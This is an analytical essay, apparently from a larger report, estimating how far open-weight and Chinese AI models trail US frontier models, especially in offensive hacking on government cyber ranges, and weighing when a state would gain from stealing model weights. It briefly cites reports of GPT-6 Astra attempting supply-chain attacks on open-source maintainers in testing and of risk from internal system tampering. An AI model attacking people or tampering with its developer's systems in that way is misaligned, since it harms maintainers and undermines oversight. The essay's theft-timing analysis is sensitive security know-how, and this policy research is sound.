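Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that American leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the US was six to 12 months ahead, and that this lead might have collapsed. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. GPT-5.6 Sol had been out for a week and Fable 5 for about five weeks.

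scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, looked at what those 35 tests covered. Two-thirds were about vision or agent work. None involved very long documents, and there was little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

scaling01 then computed the lag on two indexes. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score of 155.5. scaling01 trusts the second figure more, because 58% of the Artificial Analysis index rests on agent tasks and short programming problems, where K3 is strongest.

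But the statistical method can't be the whole explanation. datamager (2026) built another index with item response theory, on which K3 scored 1846 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1900. That was the smallest gap between open and closed models since early 2023. The frontier had risen nearly 1,900 points in three and a half years, so 54 points is a little more than a month of progress at the average pace. The two indexes probably disagree because they use different benchmarks.

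All these lags measure how long ago the frontier reached the followers' current level, but a state that waits needs to know how long it will take to reach the current frontier. scaling01 also estimated this wait for Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026, which K3 did not come near. If the Chinese trend on the ECI continues, it will reach Mythos Preview's score on 7 March 2027, eleven months after that model appeared, with a range of about nine to 14 months. The forecast assumes a linear trend, and the ECI score for Mythos Preview was converted from Anthropic's own figures. Still, the estimated wait is about six months longer than the backward-looking lag of about five months from the same data.

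### The forecast of a zero gap

In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a trend line through open models' shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index, and it reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin then repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks from the same firm and showed that the line was a poor guide, because the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. Open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two in programming, but they had fallen moderately further behind on most of the other tests.

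For a while in the autumn, the forecast looked good. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported its score on the index as 55. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. No model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had scored so well relative to the frontier before. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so Moonshot made this gain in three months without training a new model from scratch.

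But on 4 December, a day after the forecast date, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index. On the Progress Index, a separate Artificial Analysis measure that uses item response theory, K3.1 Pro had taken 93 days to match an American closed model. So the gap on 3 December was not zero. If the 93 days end at K3.1 Pro's October launch, the level it matched was nearly four and a half months old by 3 December.

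The score gap grew from 3 points to 11 or 12 in six weeks, and Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between. Its *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a November comparison of open-weight models, gives K3.1 Pro 46 points on version 5.0.1 of the index, 9 fewer than in October, though the model is the same. The new tests may suit its closed rivals better, and closed developers may also have moved ahead. The published scores do not show how much each of these contributed.

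The open models' standing in the November comparison also depended heavily on one company, Moonshot. The next-best open model, Tencent's Hy4, scored 35 points, and DeepSeek's best scored 33. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro closed, the gap between the top closed models and the best open model would have been 22 or 23 points, about twice the actual gap.

People who want to run such a model independently have to wait slightly longer. Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro as a paid service and promised to release the weights twelve days later, on 4 November. The files are now available on the model's page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, on the sharing site Hugging Face.

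### Whether the gap is shrinking

| Source | What it measures | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Best open model on the Artificial Analysis index | 9.8 months (December 2024) | 3.4 months (June 2026) |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Time to match an era's first closed model | 8.5 months (May 2025) | 4.8 months (April 2026) |
| Dborin | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months (2024) | Just under 5 months (June 2026) |
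| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3.5 months (average, 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (average, January to May 2026) |
| Ihle | Private benchmarks | Smallest around January 2025 | 8 to 10 months (May 2026) |

Followers' lag in programming and agent work shrank from late 2024 until at least October 2026. On broad measures, the lag has been roughly steady at four to six months since 2025, and on private tests it has grown. The rise in Epoch's estimate from 3.5 to 4 months is too small to count as growth, especially as the method changed between the two estimates.

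The trend also depends heavily on the starting date, because the lag jumps whenever somebody releases a model. DeepSeek V3 was almost ten months behind in December 2024. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which was only about four months behind OpenAI's first reasoning model. A trend line slopes steeply down if it starts at V3 but up if it starts at R1, so developers and governments can each choose a starting date that supports their case.

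For the argument about theft, the size of the lag matters more than how fast it is changing. If the lag is four to six months and not shrinking, a thief still has some time to use a stolen model before followers catch up.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

A developer can raise a benchmark score without making the model much more useful. The crudest way is to train on the test questions, which may happen by accident because public questions and answers on the web end up in training data. A developer can also train the model on practice tasks written to closely resemble the benchmark. The model then gets better at such tasks, but the improvement may not carry over to anything else.

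Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models focus more on benchmarks, which would make the true gap larger than its index shows. Interconnects AI, a newsletter, also presumes that Chinese developers focus on benchmarks slightly more than American ones. It notes that open models are very far behind on unusual tests such as WeirdML, which sets unfamiliar machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI-2, which sets puzzles. But it considers the Chinese models strong and says it would be naive to dismiss them as good only at tests.

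Open models trail by a similar amount on new kinds of task. In September 2026 Epoch AI tested whether models could reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. According to Epoch's *Open-weight models*, the best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. Epoch found a similar lag on hacking tests.

People can also prefer a model that scores lower. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose themselves, yet they and their coworkers still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model, which a thief who took only the weights would not get, and partly to benchmarks being a weak measure of performance on real work.

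Reliability on long jobs is the hardest ability to infer from a benchmark score. Suppose one model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and another 98% of the time. They would score one point apart on a benchmark of single steps, but on a 100-step job that a single uncorrected mistake would ruin, the first would succeed 37% of the time and the second only 13%.

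## How far followers trail on government and held-out tests

The American and British governments have tested the leading Chinese models, partly with questions that developers could not have trained on. In most of these tests the Chinese models were four to eight months behind American ones, which is not much longer than the lag on broad public benchmarks. In hacking, however, a lag of a few months has recently meant a very large difference in what the models can do, and hacking is one of the main reasons a state might want a frontier model.

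### DeepSeek V4 Pro in American tests

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks in five domains, including two held-out tests. One was PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. The other was a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that few outsiders can have seen.

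| Benchmark | Held out? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | Yes | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software) | Yes | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | No | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | No | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | No | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Three mathematics competitions | No | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |

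CAISI concluded that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The two assessments differ because, as the table shows, V4 is close to the leaders on exam questions but far behind on puzzles, hacking and PortBench.

CAISI combines the results into one score for each model, using a form of item response theory. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. (CAISI's later reports equate 400 points with a factor of ten, which would raise the multiplier to about 14.) At 12.5, GPT-5.5 would solve 93% of tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving, and 58% of those that V4 has a one-in-ten chance of solving.

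### Whether CAISI's choice of tests was fair

A sceptic could object that CAISI, an American agency, chose tests on which a Chinese model does badly. CAISI gives each domain equal weight, so the puzzles and the hacking test each count for about a fifth of V4's score, and PortBench for about a tenth. Roughly half the score therefore depends on the three tests where V4 was furthest behind, and DeepSeek's own report included none of them.

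CAISI responds that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. This rules out dropping tests after V4 had done well on them, but it doesn't show that the set was balanced. DeepSeek also chose the benchmarks it reported, and it had an obvious interest in looking good.

Another possible objection is that CAISI ran the model badly. CAISI ran V4 on servers it rented, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. This suggests the set-up worked for exam questions, but because GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, it is little evidence that the set-up worked for long jobs with software tools, where V4 was much weaker.

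CAISI also capped the tokens each model could use on these jobs. It says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably for reasons like this. The caps were the same for every model, so they would distort the comparison only if V4 needs more tokens than its rivals. The hacking score is less certain than the others because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the challenges and estimated the full result statistically.

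Ihle's comparison from the same month, though, found a lag similar to the eight-month figure, at eight to ten months on private benchmarks.

### GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) found a shorter lag for that model, released in June. CAISI judged its overall ability to be on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability to be on par with that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

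Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard programming benchmarks. On PortBench, a held-out test, the model scored 42%, well below even Opus 4.6. As with V4, the developer's figures made the model look several months more advanced than the held-out test did.

The lag in hacking was four months, but American models had improved a great deal in that time. The assessment includes ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and measures how powerful an attack it can build from that flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

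### Why hacking ability matters to a state

A state gains little from stealing a model that scores 99% on a mathematics competition if it can download one that scores 96%. But in hacking, a somewhat better model may break into a system that a weaker one can't.

Timing also matters more because defenders repair flaws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that the company had used Mythos to identify tens of thousands of flaws and that only a small fraction had been fixed, according to *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A thief who had Mythos that month could have searched for the same flaws while most were still open. A state that waited half a year for a free model of equal ability would have found fewer left. So the first months with such a model may be worth much more than later ones.

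### Hacking tests in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this lag as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as today's best. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

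The lower part of that range comes from 70 tasks, each testing one narrow skill, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. Eighteen require only a general technical background, and eight require at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

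The gap was larger on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a small company's network of about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the hacking frontier even when it came out.

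AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. A model may also stall because it can't sustain a long task, rather than because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step. The difference may not matter much to a state, since either weakness would stop an unsupervised attack.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, models with a lead of four to seven months can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as followers' models can.

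### The joint test of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models at hacking. It came out a week after Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026, when K3 seemed to have nearly closed the gap.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
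| Average steps completed in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

ExploitBench gives partial credit, so the 32% understates how far K3 trailed. The most serious result an attacker can achieve is arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on the target. K3 never achieved it in 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average.

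K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April, when AISI recorded three successes in ten attempts and an average of 22 steps. A Chinese model therefore completed the attack three months after the first American one, but less reliably than that model had.

A model that succeeds once in ten attempts might be good enough for a state, because ten attempts with a one-in-ten chance each would succeed at least once 65% of the time. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, each failed attempt would give the target a chance to notice, so the more reliable model would have a larger advantage than the test shows.

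The two institutes called their results preliminary. They ran only a few tests on K3 because of how it was hosted before its weights came out, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The Decoder suggests that K3 may have learned from the answers of American models whose safeguards block advanced hacking questions, which would leave it weak at advanced hacking.

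### Later tests of Chinese models

By October the best open model for hacking was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. They used Epoch AI's cyber index, a hacking-only version of its capabilities index. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. The lag is longer than the four months Epoch found for general ability in May.

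The security company Irregular had similar results when it tested GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. No other open model had done as well, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models.

A trailing model can still be dangerous. Software makers often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, which can reveal the flaw to attackers. In late October, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. A state can already download a model capable of such attacks, and would need a stolen one mainly for harder targets.

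### How far the leaders have moved

American models improved quickly over the same period. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Irregular's tests were harder. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model had a 39% success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category.

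AISI's most difficult range, Zero Energy, follows many of the usual rules of good defence and has no deliberate way in, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, where the builders left a route for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A set-up error helped the two Astra models somewhat by giving them extra access at the start.

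*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, typically in 15.4 hours and for $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, typically in 42.6 hours and for $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

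AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

A week later, AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compared Moonshot's model with Mythos 5 on three of AISI's newer ranges.

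| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (small company, basic defences) | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced (attack from outside, stronger defences) | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, which led AISI to conclude that the gap had broadly held since July. It also reports that each successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42.

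The last row matters most to a state deciding whether to steal a model. A state that stole GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026 would have gained a model that broke into Zero Energy on every attempt, while the best open model failed every time. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027, so a state that chose not to steal would wait between a few weeks and a year.

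The published weights may also be weaker than what China could use. Moonshot AI measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before releasing the weights. If Moonshot kept an earlier version and Chinese agencies could get it, China would reach a given level of hacking ability sooner than Russia. AISI's December test could not detect such a difference because it did not measure attack writing as a separate skill.

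### Amodei's estimate

Amodei guessed in a 5 May 2026 interview about AI-enabled cyberattacks that other laboratories were one to three months behind Anthropic and that Chinese models were "maybe six to 12 months behind", Lichtenberg reports. He thought this was roughly the time left to fix the flaws Mythos had found.

| Test | Chinese model | Measured lag in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
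| AISI, narrow tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–5 months |
| AISI, ranges, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, ranges, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4.5 months |

The measured lags overlap only the lower end of Amodei's range. But he was forecasting how long Chinese developers would take to match Mythos. That wait can be much longer than a backward-looking lag when a new model is far ahead, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's cyber index.

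The December test allows a rough check of Amodei's guess. If Mythos 5 was at least as good at attacking networks as Mythos Preview, K3.1 Pro reached Mythos Preview's level six to seven months after Mythos Preview appeared. That fits the short end of his guess. But AISI tested only attacks on simulated networks, and Amodei was mostly talking about finding flaws in software.

### What the tests leave out

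AISI says it made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI, for example, found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. A state that relied on an open model could spend months on prompts, tools and further training, which would reduce the lag.

Token limits may hide even more ability. In a Lyptus Research study described by The Decoder, GPT-5.3-Codex could handle hacking tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The study found that the length of tasks models could handle doubled every 5.7 months, so five times the tokens was worth about ten months of progress. Open models were 5.7 months behind, and a state might close that gap by giving them more tokens, if they gained as much from them as GPT-5.3-Codex did. A state could probably afford the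 extra tokens, since AISI estimated that one full-length run on "The Last Ones" cost $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.6.

More tokens do not always help a follower catch up, because the leaders can use them too. When AISI raised the token limit on its narrow tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million and used a larger set of tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models as before. On the range, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled before it ran out of tokens.

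The testers switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, such as the filters that block hacking requests. Paying customers therefore get less help with attacks than the testers did, but a thief would get about as much, because the filters are separate from the weights. Safeguards add to the advantage of stealing a model over buying access, and a subscription won't be enough for a state that wants to use one for hacking.

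Ten or twelve runs per range are too few to detect small differences. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so K3.1 Pro's three successes and Mythos 5's two are too close to tell which model is better. The difference on Zero Energy is too large to be luck, because a model with a true success rate of 25% would fail 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time.

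All these tests measure a model working alone. A state with experienced hackers might be able to finish an attack that K3 could only begin, which would make an open model more useful to that state than the model's score suggests. A state without such hackers depends more on what the model can do by itself, so it would gain more from the step up to GPT-6.2 Astra, but it is also less likely to be able to steal that model.

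## What developers disclose about unreleased models and their security

Most lags measured so far start on the day a company released a model. But a developer has the model for weeks or months before release, and a thief inside its network could take it then. That time adds to the measured lag. In the worked example, theft lost $50 million on average when the state would otherwise have waited four months for an equal model. If the thief takes the model two months before release, the wait is six months and theft gains $50 million on average.

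### How long the best models stay inside

Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, wrote that the developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep the underlying models in-house for months before releasing them. Their example was an OpenAI model that had performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but was still months from release when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

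Companies rarely say when they finished a model, so outsiders have to go by the first public sign of it. For Anthropic's Mythos, that sign came by 29 March 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company was privately warning senior officials about the model's hacking ability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that Anthropic gave access only to a few major technology companies, through Project Glasswing. Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, came out on 9 June, just over ten weeks after the Axios report.

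The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in British network tests and came out four and a half months after it. A state that had stolen Mythos Preview on the day it was announced would have had it for about six and a half months before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

OpenAI's mathematics model is harder to date. Live Science reported that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, on 8 September 2026. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) guesses that the model behind the Navier–Stokes solution was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same base. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra as available through the marketplace OpenRouter by 18 November.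 If gw is right, OpenAI had the base model for about ten weeks before customers could use it, though the lead could be longer if the guess is wrong.

The gap between unreleased and public models sometimes looks smaller. In August, Anthropic revealed two unreleased successors to Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Staff were already using Model 2 heavily, though Anthropic considered it a smaller leap than Mythos Preview. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) examines a graph of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Model 2 and another internal model were only 1.6 to 1.7 points away from public models with the same dates. That is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year, or six weeks at the 14 points a year that Epoch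 AI measured for the field.

In these cases, the unreleased lead was roughly three weeks to two and a half months. This is probably an underestimate, because a company may use a model for some time before outsiders hear of it. With a public lag of four to six months added, a state that relies on open releases waits about five to eight and a half months. If a company never releases a model, the state waits until somebody else builds an equal one.

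### What a thief would have gained from Mythos Preview

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month as Mythos Preview, was three months ahead of the trend. Mythos Preview's lead over its nearest rival was therefore closer to four months than seven.

Epoch AI's review distinguishes between two skills an attacker needs, finding software flaws and building working attacks on known flaws. Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at building attacks, but it is less certain that it was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for the search, and earlier models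 might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. In curl, one of the world's most heavily checked programs, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

A state that already knew of unrepaired flaws would probably have gained more from the theft than a state that needed the model to find them.

What a thief gained would also have depended on when the theft happened. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview had two versions, an early checkpoint (a copy saved during development) and the much stronger version that Glasswing members received in April. The early checkpoint was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, so stealing it would have given a thief little beyond what OpenAI's customers could soon buy, except freedom from OpenAI's filters.

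Mythos may have had only a slight lead in general ability. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* describes a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam in which Mythos moved Anthropic from well below OpenAI to narrowly ahead of it, without speeding up the frontier as a whole. The commentator Ryan Greenblatt argues that the calculation doesn't mean much.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

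loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

*N* is the number of tokens in the text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing breakthroughs in mathematics, according to overfeed.news. By this formula, the typical probability of the right token rose from 40% to 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR post, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The fit leaves out an internal model that also appears in the record. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and that model, so OpenAI had a better base model than any it was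 selling.

That gap is hard to convert into months because the answer depends on the pace of improvement. Lowering the loss by 0.01 takes a little over three weeks at the recent pace but five and a half months at the old one. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the recent pace and about three years at the old one.

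The recent pace may not last. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once in a model code-named Spud, around March 2026. If so, much of the fall was OpenAI catching up on its own delays. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it had little test data.

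Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. By this measure, GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, because OpenAI's progress in between came mostly from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and similarly noted that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no matching break in its trend. METR tentatively explains this by differences in how well models use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

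Publishing the record could also make theft more tempting. Pachocki acknowledges that it shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. A government that learns of a much better internal model will realise that catching up will take longer than it would expect from the released models.

### Whether a stolen model would speed up research

Any research progress that a thief makes with a stolen model counts towards *A* in the formula. The best evidence of how much that might be is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice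 as Fast* (2026), METR estimated a factor of 1.9 from benchmark scores and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the scores of public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Only the scores of internal models rule that out.

If AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase in Anthropic's pace, it raised that pace to about 1.7 times the old one. A thief who got the same boost for four months would gain about three extra months of ordinary progress. This overstates the gain, because a state that can download a good open model already has part of the boost. Anthropic also has far more chips. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute to run their own models as ordinary users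 have.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, some of the know-how that would help a rival most would not come with stolen weights.

What a thief gains from a stolen model depends on how much better it is than the best model the thief could have had anyway. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared two models released four months apart, about the size of the public lag. METR randomly gave participants either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, and eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of Opus 4.6 users in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. The study tested only one task, with an easily measured goal, but it shows that four months of model progress can save a researcher a lot of time.

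*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. Its eight open-ended tasks covered areas such as selecting training data and protecting models against hostile prompts. The model under test proposed experiments, and a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single Nvidia H100 AI chip. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions, and *TasteVal* compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

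The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as those experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the chip time to reach the same score. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, an unreleased model with a two-month lead would be about 1.6 times as efficient as the best released one, and one with a six-month lead would be four times as efficient.

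Other results from the study are less impressive:

- The quality of the models' final results doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.
- None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature.
- On four of the tasks, hiding the scoring rule from the models roughly halved their efficiency, although with so few tasks this could be chance.

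Models with these strengths might help a follower more with catching up than with overtaking, since it can make progress by refining existing methods.

The study does not show that a thief with few chips would benefit as much. Jaffe and Sherburn stress that "twice as efficient" means finishing in half the time on the same hardware, not that the work needs half the hardware. Frontier researchers also run many experiments at once on far larger clusters.

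The efficiency figure also excludes the chips needed to run the model itself. In runs with Opus 4.8, using the models cost an average of $190 at customer prices, while 40 hours on the H100 cost $100. If a thief had to move half its experimental chips to running the stolen model, an advantage of 2.3 would shrink to about 1.15, even if time and chips were interchangeable.

Anthropic also sells access to Opus 5.5. A laboratory that can buy it gets the same help without stealing anything, though Anthropic can see its questions.

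The research value of internal models may still be rising quickly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Internal models as the main target

Delaney and Acharya argue that a state that wants to reach the frontier, rather than follow closely behind it, would have to steal internal models soon after they are trained. By the time a company releases a model, it may already be using a better one internally. Training runs are approaching $1 billion and export controls limit China's access to chips, so they think theft could be far more attractive than building a model.

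The Cipher Brief adds that Chinese developers could distil a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones. With the weights, they could generate as many answers as their chips allowed without the original developer noticing or cutting them off.

An unreleased model is usually the most valuable one to steal, but the thief has to get it early. In the worked example, with a two-month unreleased lead, theft gains $50 million on the day the model is finished, breaks even a month later, and loses $50 million on release day. A thief would therefore need to be inside the network already or get in within weeks. But a thief who steals too early may get only a weaker checkpoint, as the two versions of Mythos Preview show.

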